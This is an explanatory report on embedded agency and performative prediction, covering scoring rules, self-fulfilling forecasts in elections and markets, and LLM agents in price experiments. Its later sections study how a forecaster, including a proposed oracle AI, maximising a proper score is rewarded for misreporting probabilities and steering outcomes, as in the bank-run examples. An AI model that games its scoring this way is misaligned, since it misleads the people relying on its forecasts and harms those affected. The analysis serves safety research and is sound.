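# Forecasters inside the world they predict: embedded agency and the missing Cartesian boundary

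## What it means to forecast from outside the world

A probabilistic forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a possible future event, such as a 0.6 chance of rain tomorrow or a 0.3 chance that the governor loses her seat. Meteorologists, economists, pollsters and machine-learning systems make such forecasts every day, and statisticians have built a large theory of how to produce and grade them. Almost all of that theory treats the forecaster as a spectator who doesn't affect the event. She studies the evidence, reports a probability, and is scored once the outcome is known.

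That description is fair for rain, but less fair for an election, because voters read forecasts. It is worse still for share prices, because many of the people whose trades set the price also read forecasts of it. Forecasters like these, who are part of the world they predict, are *embedded forecasters*. They lack a *Cartesian boundary*, the assumed separation between a forecaster (or any agent) and its world that can be crossed only through fixed input and output channels.

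The world can affect a truly Cartesian agent only by sending it information. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, a reference entry on the LessWrong forum, gives two examples of events that would violate this separation. An agent could eat a psychedelic mushroom, which would alter how it thinks as well as what it perceives, or it could drop an anvil on its own head.

### The player and the robot

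*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the fullest account of what is lost when the boundary is missing. The paper, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the theory of artificial intelligence, compares two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. Emmy is a robot inside the environment she is trying to influence.

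For Alexei, the game is a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He can work out what each available sequence of presses would produce and pick the best. Emmy has no such function, because her choice of action is itself a fact about the environment. In ordinary probability theory, she would calculate how likely a result B is if she does A by dividing the probability of A and B together by the probability of A. But if she knows herself well enough to be certain that she won't do A, both probabilities are zero and the formula gives 0/0. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. If the agent is certain it will take the ten, it cannot use this formula to work out what would happen if it took the five.

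Alexei and Emmy also differ in size relative to their worlds. Alexei can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, so he only has to learn which one it is. Textbook Bayesian reasoning works this way, starting with a large stock of possible worlds and ruling out those that the observations contradict. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she cannot store even one complete and accurate model of it, let alone a stock of them.

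Alexei also never has to think about himself, because his brain isn't in the game. Emmy is made of the same material as everything around her, so a fully detailed model of her world would have to include a model of Emmy as big as she is. "An agent can't fit inside its own head," as Demski and Garrabrant put it. They add that because Emmy is made of parts, she can rebuild herself, for better or worse, and some of her parts can work against the rest. Self-modification and internal conflict matter a good deal for robots but less for forecasters.

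These differences overlap. For instance, a world much larger than the agent might contain copies of it, which would make it unclear where the agent's outputs enter the world.

Every theory idealises, as mechanics does with frictionless planes, and Demski and Garrabrant accept some idealisation. They don't mind a model that no computer could ever run, and they are happy to learn from AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that they treat as the best available theory of Alexei. They object when an idealisation removes the very thing one wanted to understand. Whether it does so in forecasting depends on the forecast. Looking at how scoring works while the boundary holds helps show what the boundary contributes.

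### Scoring a forecaster who cannot touch the weather

Alexei's button presses change the game through a channel he understands. The theory of scoring has a stricter requirement, that the forecaster's output have no effect on the event.

The theory grew out of weather forecasting, where nobody had reason to worry about such effects. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried instead that grading would influence the forecasts. Forecasters at the United States Weather Bureau knew how their superiors would grade them, and they hedged because it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to predict the weather. To remove the incentive to hedge, Brier proposed a penalty based on the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counted as 1 for rain and 0 for none. In his example it rained on three occasions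 out of ten. A forecaster with no skill would have received a penalty of 0.42 for saying 0.3 every time, or 0.44 for saying 0.2 every time. The actual forecasts, which varied with the occasion, received a penalty of 0.19.

Brier's score was a penalty, and it counted the rain and no-rain errors separately, which doubles it. The version in use here is minus the squared difference, so that higher is better and 0 is perfect. Let q be the true probability of the event and p the probability that the forecaster reports. With probability q the event happens and she scores −(1−p)²; otherwise she scores −p². Her expected score is

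−q(1−p)² − (1−q)p².

Multiplying out and regrouping turns this into −(p−q)² − q(1−q). The second part does not contain p, so nothing she reports can alter it. The first part is never positive, and it reaches zero only when p = q. Honesty is therefore the best policy, and the only best one. Here are the numbers for q = 0.6:

| Report p | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Expected score |
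|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 | −0.60 |
| 0.3 | −0.49 | −0.09 | −0.33 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.6 | −0.16 | −0.36 | −0.24 |
| 0.8 | −0.04 | −0.64 | −0.28 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.40 |

Without the squaring, the bureau would penalize forecasters by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. At q = 0.6, an honest report would then score −0.48 on average, while a report of 1 would score −0.40, so every forecaster who thought rain a little more likely than not would report it as certain.

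A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster whose best judgement is the distribution Q cannot raise her expected score by reporting a different distribution P, and *strictly proper* if every different report lowers it. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives this definition for forecasts of any kind. Both the Brier score and the logarithmic score are proper. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

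For a fixed report p, the expected Brier score is a straight line in the true probability q. The best expected score available at each q is −q(1−q), a curve that is 0 at both ends and falls to −0.25 in the middle. Each report's line touches this curve at q = p and lies below it everywhere else. Choosing a report therefore means choosing a tangent, and the highest tangent at any given q is the one that touches the curve there. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, mild technical conditions aside, every strictly proper rule has this form, with some strictly convex curve in place of −q(1−q). According to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the computer scientist John McCarthy had in 1956 produced a general characterisation for events with finitely many outcomes.

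The argument compares all the tangents at a single q, so it does not apply to a forecaster whose choice of tangent also shifts q. McCarthy knew this. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, quote the fourth assumption of his 1956 paper, that neither the forecaster nor the client who pays for the forecast can influence the event. They observe that most work on scoring rules since then has rested on the same assumption.

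The assumption has two parts, one about the forecaster and one about the client. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the problem of paying a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed. The first difficulty is getting him to state the probabilities he actually holds. The client then takes some action i, the weather turns out to be j, and the client's profit depends on both. The client can act on the forecast, for example by cancelling a picnic, but his choice of i cannot change j. That is obviously true for weather, but obviously false if the client is a central bank or a health ministry. In the same letter, McCarthy also discussed contractors, whose efforts do determine the outcome they are paid for, and admitted that for this case he didn't "even have conjectures of precise theorems".

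### When the probability depends on the forecast

To drop the assumption that q is fixed, *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) replaces q with a function f, which this report calls the *response function*. If the forecaster reports p, the true probability of the event becomes f(p). The spectator's world is the special case in which f(p) = q for every p.

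Suppose a radio station broadcasts the probability of a jam on the ring road. If it announced zero, everybody would set out as usual and the road would jam with probability 0.8. Drivers stay away in proportion to the announced probability p, so the actual probability of a jam is f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. An analyst who ignores the broadcast's effect on drivers will forecast 0.8. Announcing 0.8 lowers the probability to 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, so the forecast is badly wrong, although the analyst understood the traffic. If the station announces 0.5 instead, the probability becomes 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the forecast is right.

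A report with f(p) = p is a *fixed point*, a forecast that is still correct after the forecaster has made it. Boeken and colleagues define a correct forecast this way wherever forecasts have effects. Fixed points matter in practice because a listener can conclude very little from hearing p if p and f(p) may lie far apart.

When f is constant, its only fixed point is q, which is why the older theory never needed the concept. Other response functions can have several fixed points or none. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a response function for a newspaper's forecast of a bank run, with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Each of these forecasts would prove correct if the newspaper printed it, so the risk of a run depends on which one it prints. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a case with no fixed point, in which a cartographer has to map the final route of a road still under construction. The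 cartographer knows that the builders will see the map and then choose a different route to prove it wrong, so no map can be correct.

Even when a fixed point exists, a forecaster trying to maximize its score may prefer to report something else. This problem is easy to confuse with the separate question of whether a correct forecast exists.

### Four ways for the boundary to fail

The response function captures only some of what can go wrong for an embedded forecaster. The boundary can fail in four ways, which the following cases cover in order.

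The most familiar failure comes from publication. Voters, drivers, depositors or ministers learn the forecast and behave differently, and f describes how. We can identify this failure by asking whether the problem would go away if the forecaster sealed her forecast in an envelope until the event was over. In the radio station example it would, because the jam would have its probability of 0.8 and the analyst would be right, but the forecast would be no use to drivers.

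The envelope does not help if the forecaster acts on the event herself. Someone who has bet that a company will miss a deadline may be able to cause the delay. The probability then depends on her actions as well as her report, so a function of p alone no longer describes the situation. Her forecasts may still be very accurate, because she can arrange for them to come true.

A belief can change the outcome even if the believer doesn't announce it or intend to act on it. For example, a speaker who expects to freeze on stage is more likely to freeze. The response function still applies, but p now stands for what she believes, and it is hard to see how she could keep that belief from affecting her performance. A forecast can also affect the outcome through something other than the forecaster's own behavior. A device with a copy of the forecaster's program could compute the forecast and respond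 to it before anyone published it.

Finally, a forecaster may have trouble even when nothing reacts to her forecast, because she is part of the world she has to model. For example, a computer might have to predict, to the last watt-hour, how much electricity its own building will use tonight, even though nobody will read the prediction before morning. The computer draws power while it calculates, so the right answer depends partly on how long the calculation takes, and an accurate model of the building has to include the computer.

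## Election and price forecasts that change the result

In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, argued in his postdoctoral thesis that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. As *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) summarises his reasoning, a forecast with enough authority and reach causes economic activity that affects the quantities the forecaster was trying to predict. Morgenstern concluded that such forecasts are invalid, and he thought the same about forecasts of social events in general.

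In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term *self-fulfilling prophecy* for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) retells his main illustration, an invented bank run. Depositors believe that a bank is insolvent and withdraw their money. Each withdrawal makes the remaining depositors more likely to believe the same, until the bank really does fail. They then think they were right about the bank all along, and Biggs makes this misunderstanding part of his definition. Merton had also written, in 1936, about the "suicidal prophecy", a belief that people make false by acting on it.

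A public prediction that the bank will fail changes the outcome and still comes true, like the radio station's forecast of 0.5 for the ring road. Under what conditions does such a forecast exist?

### A forecast that allows for its own effect

Two papers showed in 1954 that if an outcome responds continuously to a public forecast of it, at least one correct public forecast exists. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* dealt with prices. Herbert Simon's paper dealt with elections, in which some voters join the side that is ahead in the polls (the *bandwagon effect*) and others join the side that is behind (the *underdog effect*).

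The proof is short for a single candidate. Let p be the vote share that a pollster publishes, and let f(p) be the share that the candidate then receives. This is the earlier response function, with vote shares in place of probabilities. Let g(p) = f(p) − p, the amount by which the candidate beats the forecast. The candidate's share cannot be below 0 or above 1, so g(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) ≤ 0. If f is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump, then g is continuous too. By the intermediate value theorem, g(p) = 0 for some p from 0 to 1. At that point f(p) = p, so the forecast is a fixed point.

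Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a version of the argument that can be drawn with a pencil. The forecast runs along the bottom of a square, the result runs up the side, and the two are equal along the diagonal. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal if the pencil stays on the paper and inside the square.

Suppose a pollster privately estimates that a candidate will get 52%, and that voters who hear no forecast assume an even race. Some voters sympathise with underdogs, so each point by which the published forecast exceeds 50% costs the candidate a fifth of a point. The response function is

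f(p) = 0.52 − 0.2(p − 0.5).

If the pollster publishes 52%, the candidate gets 0.52 − 0.004, or 51.6%, and the forecast is slightly too high. To find a forecast that will still be correct after she publishes it, the pollster solves f(p) = p. This gives 1.2p = 0.62, so p is about 51.7%. She should therefore publish 51.7%, even though she would have considered that number wrong if she had kept it to herself.

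She might instead try to reach a correct forecast by adjusting hers step by step. After publishing 52% she would expect 51.6%, but publishing 51.6% would produce 51.68%, and publishing that would produce 51.664%. Every adjustment provokes a new reaction, and this regress originally made people doubt that public forecasts could be correct. In 1963 the philosopher Roger Buck took the 1954 theorem to mean that a correct forecast is possible provided the corrections converge. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that this reading was a tempting mistake.

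We can see why by making the voters more contrary. Suppose the candidate loses 1.5 points for each point the forecast is above 50%, and gains 1.5 for each point below, at least for forecasts reasonably close to 50%. Publishing 52% now produces 49%, publishing 49% produces 53.5%, and publishing 53.5% produces 46.75%. Each corrected forecast misses by more than the last. But a correct forecast still exists at 50.8%, because publishing it lowers the candidate's share by 1.2 points, from 52% to 50.8%. A pollster who knows f can calculate this forecast and publish it the first time. Whether repeated correction would have led to it is a different problem, and an important one for predictors that people retrain on the results of their own predictions.

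With three parties, the forecast is a list of three shares, and the intermediate value theorem is no longer enough. The general proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that any continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself leaves at least one point where it was. Such a set is roughly a solid shape with no holes or dents, including its edge. The possible vote shares of three parties form a triangle, so the theorem applies.

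Grunberg and Modigliani applied the same reasoning to a market. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) describes their model, in which suppliers base their price expectations partly on a published forecast, and those expectations affect the resulting price. If the price is a continuous and bounded function of the forecast, some forecast will equal the price it produces. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in social forecasting is making a good private prediction.

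According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), John Muth built on these proofs in 1961 when he proposed rational expectations, the theory that people's forecasts agree on average with the predictions of the correct economic model. Simon and Modigliani themselves both came to view rational expectations negatively.

### When several forecasts would come true

The 1954 result does not determine how many correct forecasts there are. If voters favour the underdog, there is only one, because f slopes downwards and can cross the diagonal only once. If they favour the leader, there may be more, but only if the effect is very strong. Between any two correct forecasts, the candidate's vote share has to rise by exactly as much as the forecast does, so there must be some range in which an extra point in the forecast wins the candidate at least one extra point of the vote.

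Suppose a published forecast of a candidate's vote share influences voters, so that each point above or below 50% in the forecast moves the result two points from 50% in the same direction. The result cannot fall below 40% or rise above 60%. A forecast of 52% then produces 54%, and a forecast of 55% or more produces 60%. Forecasts of 40%, 50% and 60% would all be correct, so the pollster can decide whether the candidate wins or loses and still forecast accurately. The 50% forecast is unstable, because publishing 51% instead would produce 52%, and publishing 49% would produce 48%. This example adapts a problem that Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate with a newspaper and a bank run.

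The pollster in this example has no private estimate to report unless she knows what voters would have believed without her forecast. Palacio-Vera gets a similar result from a model with two kinds of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road. "Trackers" do what they expect most others to do, like depositors in a bank run. When everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even where a correct private one is impossible.

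Correctness is therefore a weak standard for public forecasts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that this also applies to prediction algorithms. Calibrated public predictions are always achievable, but some of them explain none of the variation in the outcomes.

### Do voters respond continuously?

Critics of the theorem have mostly attacked the assumption of continuity. In 1982 the mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon had no right to use continuous variables. John Barrow repeated the objection in a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education*, writing that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". Votes are discrete because each voter picks one candidate or another, and a candidate can't receive half a vote.

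This is literally correct, but it makes little practical difference. Suppose a million people vote, the pollster forecasts a whole number of votes for a candidate, and raising the forecast by one vote never changes her result by more than nine. Her result can't be below a forecast of zero or above a forecast of a million, so as the forecast rises from zero to a million, the result must go from at or above the forecast to at or below it. Each one-vote step changes the gap between them by at most ten votes, so one of the two forecasts on either side of the crossing is wrong by at most five votes.

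Large jumps in the result are a more serious problem because they can rule out a correct forecast. Suppose voters care only about who is forecast to win. If the forecast puts a candidate above 50%, some of her supporters stay at home and she gets 49%. Otherwise they all turn out and she gets 51%. No forecast of her vote share is therefore correct. A pollster can get within a point by publishing 50%, but can't correctly predict the winner.

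Real electorates are more varied than this. One supporter might relax when her candidate is three points ahead, another at five, and a third not at all. If their thresholds are spread out enough, the jumps become many small steps and the theorem holds to a good approximation. However, *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* cites Henshel (1995) for the view that the theorem rarely applies because continuous reactions are so unlike social life. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in markets under uncertainty a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

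Aubert also doubted that mathematics alone could establish a fact about society, even the fact that something is possible. This seems fair as far as it goes, because the theorem is conditional and only observation can show whether its condition holds. His other complaint was that the proof was redundant, since everyone knows that published election forecasts sometimes come true. This complaint is weaker, because a published forecast may come true because hardly anyone took notice of it, and Morgenstern was concerned with forecasts that people do act on.

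A companion critique, *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), argued that Simon's real burden of proof was sociological and objected to treating people's reactions to social knowledge as a marginal irregularity. Simon replied to his critics in the same issue of the journal *Inquiry* and returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997).

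### What the pollster would have to know

Palacio-Vera points out that even if a correct forecast exists, the pollster would need to know the whole response function to find it. That includes how far people will believe her, because each level of belief has its own correct forecast. He considers this demanding and suspects that forecasters may never manage it.

This matters less when the effect is small. Suppose only half of the voters notice the forecast in the example of the candidate with 52% and the mild underdog effect. The correct number is then about 51.8% instead of 51.7%. A pollster who ignored her influence would publish 52% and be wrong by less than half a point. Sampling error would easily hide her mistake, since a poll of a thousand people has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

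Forecasts of the chance of winning are much more sensitive. Suppose the pollster expects the candidate to get 52% of the vote, with a standard deviation of two points. She then loses only if the estimate is too high by more than one standard deviation, so her chance of winning is 84%. Suppose also that some of her supporters stay home when they see a high number, and that she loses 0.3 points of vote share for every ten points by which the published chance exceeds 50%. Publishing 84% then lowers her expected share by about one point, to 51%. Most polls would fail to detect that change, but it lowers her true chance of winning by 15 points, to 69%. The correct number to publish is 74%, because publishing it would make her true chance 74%.

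These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to find. Researchers don't agree on whether f slopes up or down. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* says the dispute continues, and suggests that the answer may depend on the country and on whether voters are reacting to polls or to votes cast elsewhere. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, think that the bandwagon and underdog effects are both real, and trace the first to quick, rule-of-thumb thinking and the second to a concern for fairness. If they are right, the slope could differ between two elections in the same country, depending on whether voters feel that the trailing candidate has been treated badly.

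One reason for the disagreement is that popular candidates tend to do well in both polls and elections, whether or not anybody reads the polls. To isolate the effect of polls, researchers have to control what people believe. Besco (2016) did this in a survey experiment with a national sample of American citizens, and found that partisans were less likely to support a candidate who was substantially behind. The effect was especially strong among those who often discussed their vote. This suggests a bandwagon effect, at least among partisans, though the experiment measured survey answers rather than actual votes. Biggs points out that participants in such experiments often suspect that the researchers are deceiving them, so he treats the measured effects as a lower bound on the effects of sincere belief.

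### Six forecasters who set a price

In a laboratory, economists can choose the response function and see whether people find the fixed point. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, set up artificial markets in which six people forecast the price of a good for 50 periods. Their average forecast determined the price, apart from a little random noise. An earlier report by the same team, *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (2004), gives a total of 78 participants in thirteen markets.

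The experimenters paid each participant for accuracy. A perfect forecast earned 1,300 points, and the payment fell with the square of the error until it reached zero at an error of seven. Participants could see past prices and their own past forecasts, but not the others' forecasts. Each was trying to predict a price that would result from all six participants' forecasts, including her own.

There were two kinds of market. If p is the average forecast, the price before noise was

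- positive feedback: f(p) = (20/21)(p + 3)
- negative feedback: f(p) = (20/21)(123 − p)

Positive feedback resembles a stock market, where people who expect a higher price buy more and push the price up. Negative feedback resembles a crop market, where farmers who expect a higher price plant more and push the price down. Both markets have a single fixed point at p = 60, where either formula gives 20/21 × 63 = 60. The slopes are +0.95 and −0.95, so the two responses are equally strong but opposite in direction.

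However, the direction makes a large difference to what a shared mistake costs. Ignoring noise, this is what happens if all six participants submit the same forecast:

| Shared forecast | Price, positive feedback | Points each | Price, negative feedback | Points each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.5 | 1,294 | 69.5 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 1,300 | 60 | 1,300 |
| 70 | 69.5 | 1,294 | 50.5 | 0 |
| 90 | 88.6 | 1,246 | 31.4 | 0 |

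In the positive market, six people who all expect 90 earn almost as much as six who all expect 60. Only 60 is exactly correct, but any forecast they all share is nearly correct. In the negative market, if all six forecast a price ten above or below 60, they miss the actual price by almost twenty and earn nothing.

Heemeijer and colleagues found that prices under negative feedback converged quickly to the fixed point of 60, as rational expectations would predict. Under positive feedback, prices were likely to fluctuate widely and stay away from 60 for long periods. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) returned to the human data and found that prices under negative feedback typically converged within ten periods. Of the three positive-feedback markets they plot, one appeared to settle by the end, one kept fluctuating and one oscillated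 slightly above 60.

The price formulas alone don't explain these results. If everyone forecast the previous price, both markets would halve the gap to 60 about every 14 periods. People did much better under negative feedback. Under positive feedback they often did worse, apparently because they followed trends. In those markets, participants added an average of 0.67 of the latest price change to their forecasts, whereas under negative feedback they added nothing.

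Suppose the price in a positive market has just risen from 55 to 57. Participants who add 0.67 of the latest rise to the latest price will forecast 58.3, and the price will be 58.4. It kept rising because they expected it to. If they keep using this rule and there is no noise, the price passes the fixed point of 60 two periods later, and no forecast has been wrong by more than a tenth of a point. The participants therefore can't tell from their experience that the price has passed the fixed point.

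Merton's depositors were in much the same position, because their evidence confirmed a belief that they had made true themselves. The negative-feedback markets are more encouraging. The laboratory crop markets quickly reached equilibrium with no public forecaster, only participants who could see their own errors. In a 1964 theoretical study that Palacio-Vera describes, however, a crop market with an imperfect public forecaster never reached equilibrium.

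### Language models in the same markets

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also repeated the experiment with language models in place of people. They ran markets of six agents for 50 periods, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the spring of 2024, and gave them nearly the same instructions as the human participants had received. The contrast between the two kinds of market reappeared. Under negative feedback GPT-4 agents reached the fixed point in 10 to 15 periods, and GPT-3.5 agents took about 25. Under positive feedback GPT-4 agents settled quickly at a price slightly above 60, while GPT-3.5 agents produced large, slow swings.

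These figures come from agents that could see their own reasoning from the last three periods. When GPT-4 agents could see their reasoning from only one period, they didn't converge in either market, even though they always had the full history of prices. The agents also differed less from each other than people do.

Because the agents wrote down their reasons, the researchers could follow one GPT-3.5 bubble as it burst. For several periods the agents cited the upward trend and forecast further rises. Then one agent lowered its forecast by 2.5, although it still predicted an increase in its written reasoning, and the price stopped climbing. The researchers attribute the lower forecast to the randomness they had built into the models' output. Over the next few periods, the other agents began to extrapolate downwards.

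Newer models differ in how they behave. In a forecasting market run for *Machine Spirits* (2026), GPT-5 Mini and two of Google's Gemini Flash models stayed at or very near the fundamental price, the equivalent of 60 in the Amsterdam experiment. Other models produced bubbles. Those produced by Qwen3-14B formed faster than human ones and took longer to burst. Bubbles tended to appear where few agents mentioned the fundamental price and many extrapolated past prices in a non-linear, more aggressive way. The models that stayed near the fundamental price may have worked it out from the instructions, but accounts of these well-known experiments in their training data could also have helped.

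## An expert paid by a proper scoring rule

A pollster who knows exactly how voters will react to her forecast can calculate one that will still be correct after she publishes it. Whether she wants to publish it depends on how her client pays her. Under a proper scoring rule, an expert gets the highest expected score by reporting honestly, provided the forecast has no effect on the event. If it does have an effect, an expert who wants the highest expected score will usually report a number she knows to be wrong.

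### Why honesty stops paying

Under a proper rule, choosing a report means choosing a tangent to a convex curve. Let G(p) be the height of the curve at p, which is what an honest expert expects to score when the true probability is p, and let g(p) be its slope there. An expert who reports p when the true probability is q expects to score

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p).

For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1−p) and g(p) = 2p − 1. Other strictly proper rules have different G and g, so an argument about G and g in general covers all of them.

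The slope g(p) is also the expert's score if the event happens minus her score if it doesn't. If she reports 0.6 under the Brier rule, she gets −0.16 if the event happens and −0.36 if it doesn't, so she is better off by g(0.6) = 0.2 if it happens. In effect she has placed a bet on the event, which is harmless as long as she can't influence it.

Now suppose that her report matters, and replace q with the response function f(p). Oesterheld and colleagues differentiate the expected score with respect to the report. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the derivative is

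g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p).

The first term rewards accuracy. At a fixed point it is zero, because f(p) = p, which leaves f′(p)g(p), the rate at which her report moves the true probability times the size of her bet. If the fixed point is strictly between 0 and 1 and this product is not zero, she can raise her expected score by moving away from it. An honest report there can therefore maximize her expected score only if f′(p) = 0, so that a small change in her report has no effect, or g(p) = 0, so that she has no stake in the event.

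Under the Brier rule, g(p) is zero only at 0.5. The fixed point in the example of the radio station and the ring road happens to be 0.5, so an analyst paid by the Brier rule would announce the correct probability. The analyst would not do so for a road with a different fixed point.

### Two analysts who exaggerate

Suppose an analyst forecasts whether a start-up will raise its next round of funding, and investors pay attention to her. Each ten points that she adds to her forecast raise the true chance by three points:

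f(p) = 0.42 + 0.3p.

A more famous analyst moves the chance by five points for every ten:

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

In both cases the only correct forecast is 0.6. The table splits each expected Brier score into the same two parts as in the spectator's case, −(p−q)² for inaccuracy and −q(1−q) for the event's unpredictability, where q = f(p).

| Response function | Report p | True probability f(p) | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected score |
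|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 + 0.3p | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.2400 | −0.2400 |
| 0.42 + 0.3p | 0.675 | 0.6225 | −0.0028 | −0.2350 | −0.2378 |
| 0.42 + 0.3p | 0.75 | 0.645 | −0.0110 | −0.2290 | −0.2400 |
| 0.3 + 0.5p | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| 0.3 + 0.5p | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.01 | −0.21 | −0.22 |
| 0.3 + 0.5p | 1 | 0.8 | −0.04 | −0.16 | −0.20 |

The less famous analyst does best by reporting 0.675, although she knows that the chance will then be only 0.6225. Under the Brier rule, the derivative of her expected score is 2(0.42 − 0.7p) + 0.3(2p − 1), or 0.54 − 0.8p, which is zero at p = 0.675. For the famous analyst the derivative is 0.1 whatever she reports, so her best report is 1. She says the start-up is certain to get its money, knowing that it has one chance in five of failing, and her expected score is −0.20 instead of the −0.24 she would get for an honest report.

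A spectator can't change how unpredictable an event is, so she attends only to accuracy. These analysts can make the event more predictable by pushing its probability away from 0.5, and they accept some inaccuracy to do so. Close to the fixed point, they gain much more than they lose, because the loss from inaccuracy grows with the square of the error. If the less famous analyst reports 0.61 instead of 0.6, the inaccuracy lowers her expected score by about 0.00005, while the added predictability raises it by about 0.0006.

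The analyst sometimes understates the risk instead of exaggerating it. Suppose the ring road is busier than before and drivers are a little less responsive, so that f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p. The correct forecast is again 0.6, but the best report under the Brier rule is now 0.575. This lower forecast draws more drivers onto the road and raises the chance of a jam to 0.6125. She understates the risk because drivers react to a forecast in the opposite way to investors, but she still pushes the true probability away from 0.5.

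An expert may also have reason to misreport the probability of an event she can't influence. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) deals with a reporter who receives a score plus a benefit that depends on the report, such as a better chance of an overseer's approval. If the benefit rises by b for each unit of the report p, the best report under the Brier rule is q + b/2. The true probability stays at q, so the distortion only misinforms the listener, whereas the analysts also change the start-up's prospects.

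### When several forecasts would be correct

The newspaper in Oesterheld and colleagues' bank-run example could correctly put the probability of a run at 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. A correct report p earns exactly G(p), so under the Brier rule these forecasts score −0.09, −0.24 and −0.09, which makes 0.6 the worst. Under another strictly proper rule 0.6 might not come last, but it could never come first, because G is strictly convex and can't be highest at a point between two others. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any number of outcomes, a fixed point that is a weighted average of other fixed points never earns the most.

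The expert is therefore indifferent between announcing that the bank is probably safe and announcing that it will probably fail, although the difference matters to the depositors. She can also report an incorrect probability. With the response function that Oesterheld and colleagues give, she scores highest by reporting that a run is certain. The true probability of a run is then 0.946, and her score is −0.054.

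Suppose the client adds one point to the expert's Brier score whenever a run happens. The rule remains strictly proper for a spectator, whose best report doesn't change. But the bonus matters a great deal to the newspaper's expert, because she can earn it by causing a run. The three correct forecasts now score 0.01, 0.36 and 0.81, so the highest forecast is the best of the three.

If the client instead deducts a point for a run, the lowest correct forecast becomes the best of the three. This gives him some control over which way she pushes, if he knows in advance which outcome he prefers. But it doesn't make her honest, because her best report would then be about 0.02, when the true probability of a run is about 0.08.

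### Is a single fixed point harmless?

The trouble may seem to come from having several correct forecasts to choose from. When the researchers posted an early version of this work online, a reader objected to their calling every fixed point a self-fulfilling prophecy. If someone correctly predicts that the sun will rise, the prediction didn't cause the sunrise. The researchers agreed that the objection was fair, and said that the term should perhaps require at least two fixed points and that a case with only one was probably safer.

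In the published paper, Oesterheld and colleagues consider using an AI forecaster only in situations with a single, desirable fixed point. They were mainly interested in *oracle AI*, proposed systems that make forecasts but don't pursue goals in the world. The precaution works only if the system reports fixed points, and one that maximises a proper score generally won't. The researchers show that for any strictly proper rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, some response function has that probability as its only fixed point but lets the expert score higher by reporting a different probability. They can even choose the function so that the true probability always moves less than the report does.

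The argument starts from an extreme case in which every forecast comes exactly true. The expert then earns G(p) for reporting p, and since G is strictly convex, for any report in the interior, another scores higher. If the response function then changes very slightly, so that only one forecast is still correct, the report that scored higher than that forecast is no longer quite accurate. But its score has hardly changed, so it still scores higher than the correct forecast.

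A proper scoring rule can reward an expert for ruining a bank. Let p be the probability she publishes in a newspaper that the bank will survive the year, and let the true probability be 0.024 + 0.97p for forecasts up to 0.8, and 0.8 for any higher forecast. The only correct forecast is 0.8, which has an expected Brier score of −0.16. If she forecasts 0, the bank's probability of survival falls to 0.024, and her expected score rises to −0.024. Forecasting 0 gives her the best expected score, even though the bank would probably have survived if she had forecast 0.8. Her forecast is off by only 2.4 percentage points, so a check of her accuracy would not reveal the problem.

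A single fixed point is more reassuring if the forecaster ignores its own influence when choosing a report. According to a follow-up post, *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, a predictor that just tries to match its model of the world can settle only at fixed points, so having a single, safe fixed point could make the predictor safer.

### How far from the truth?

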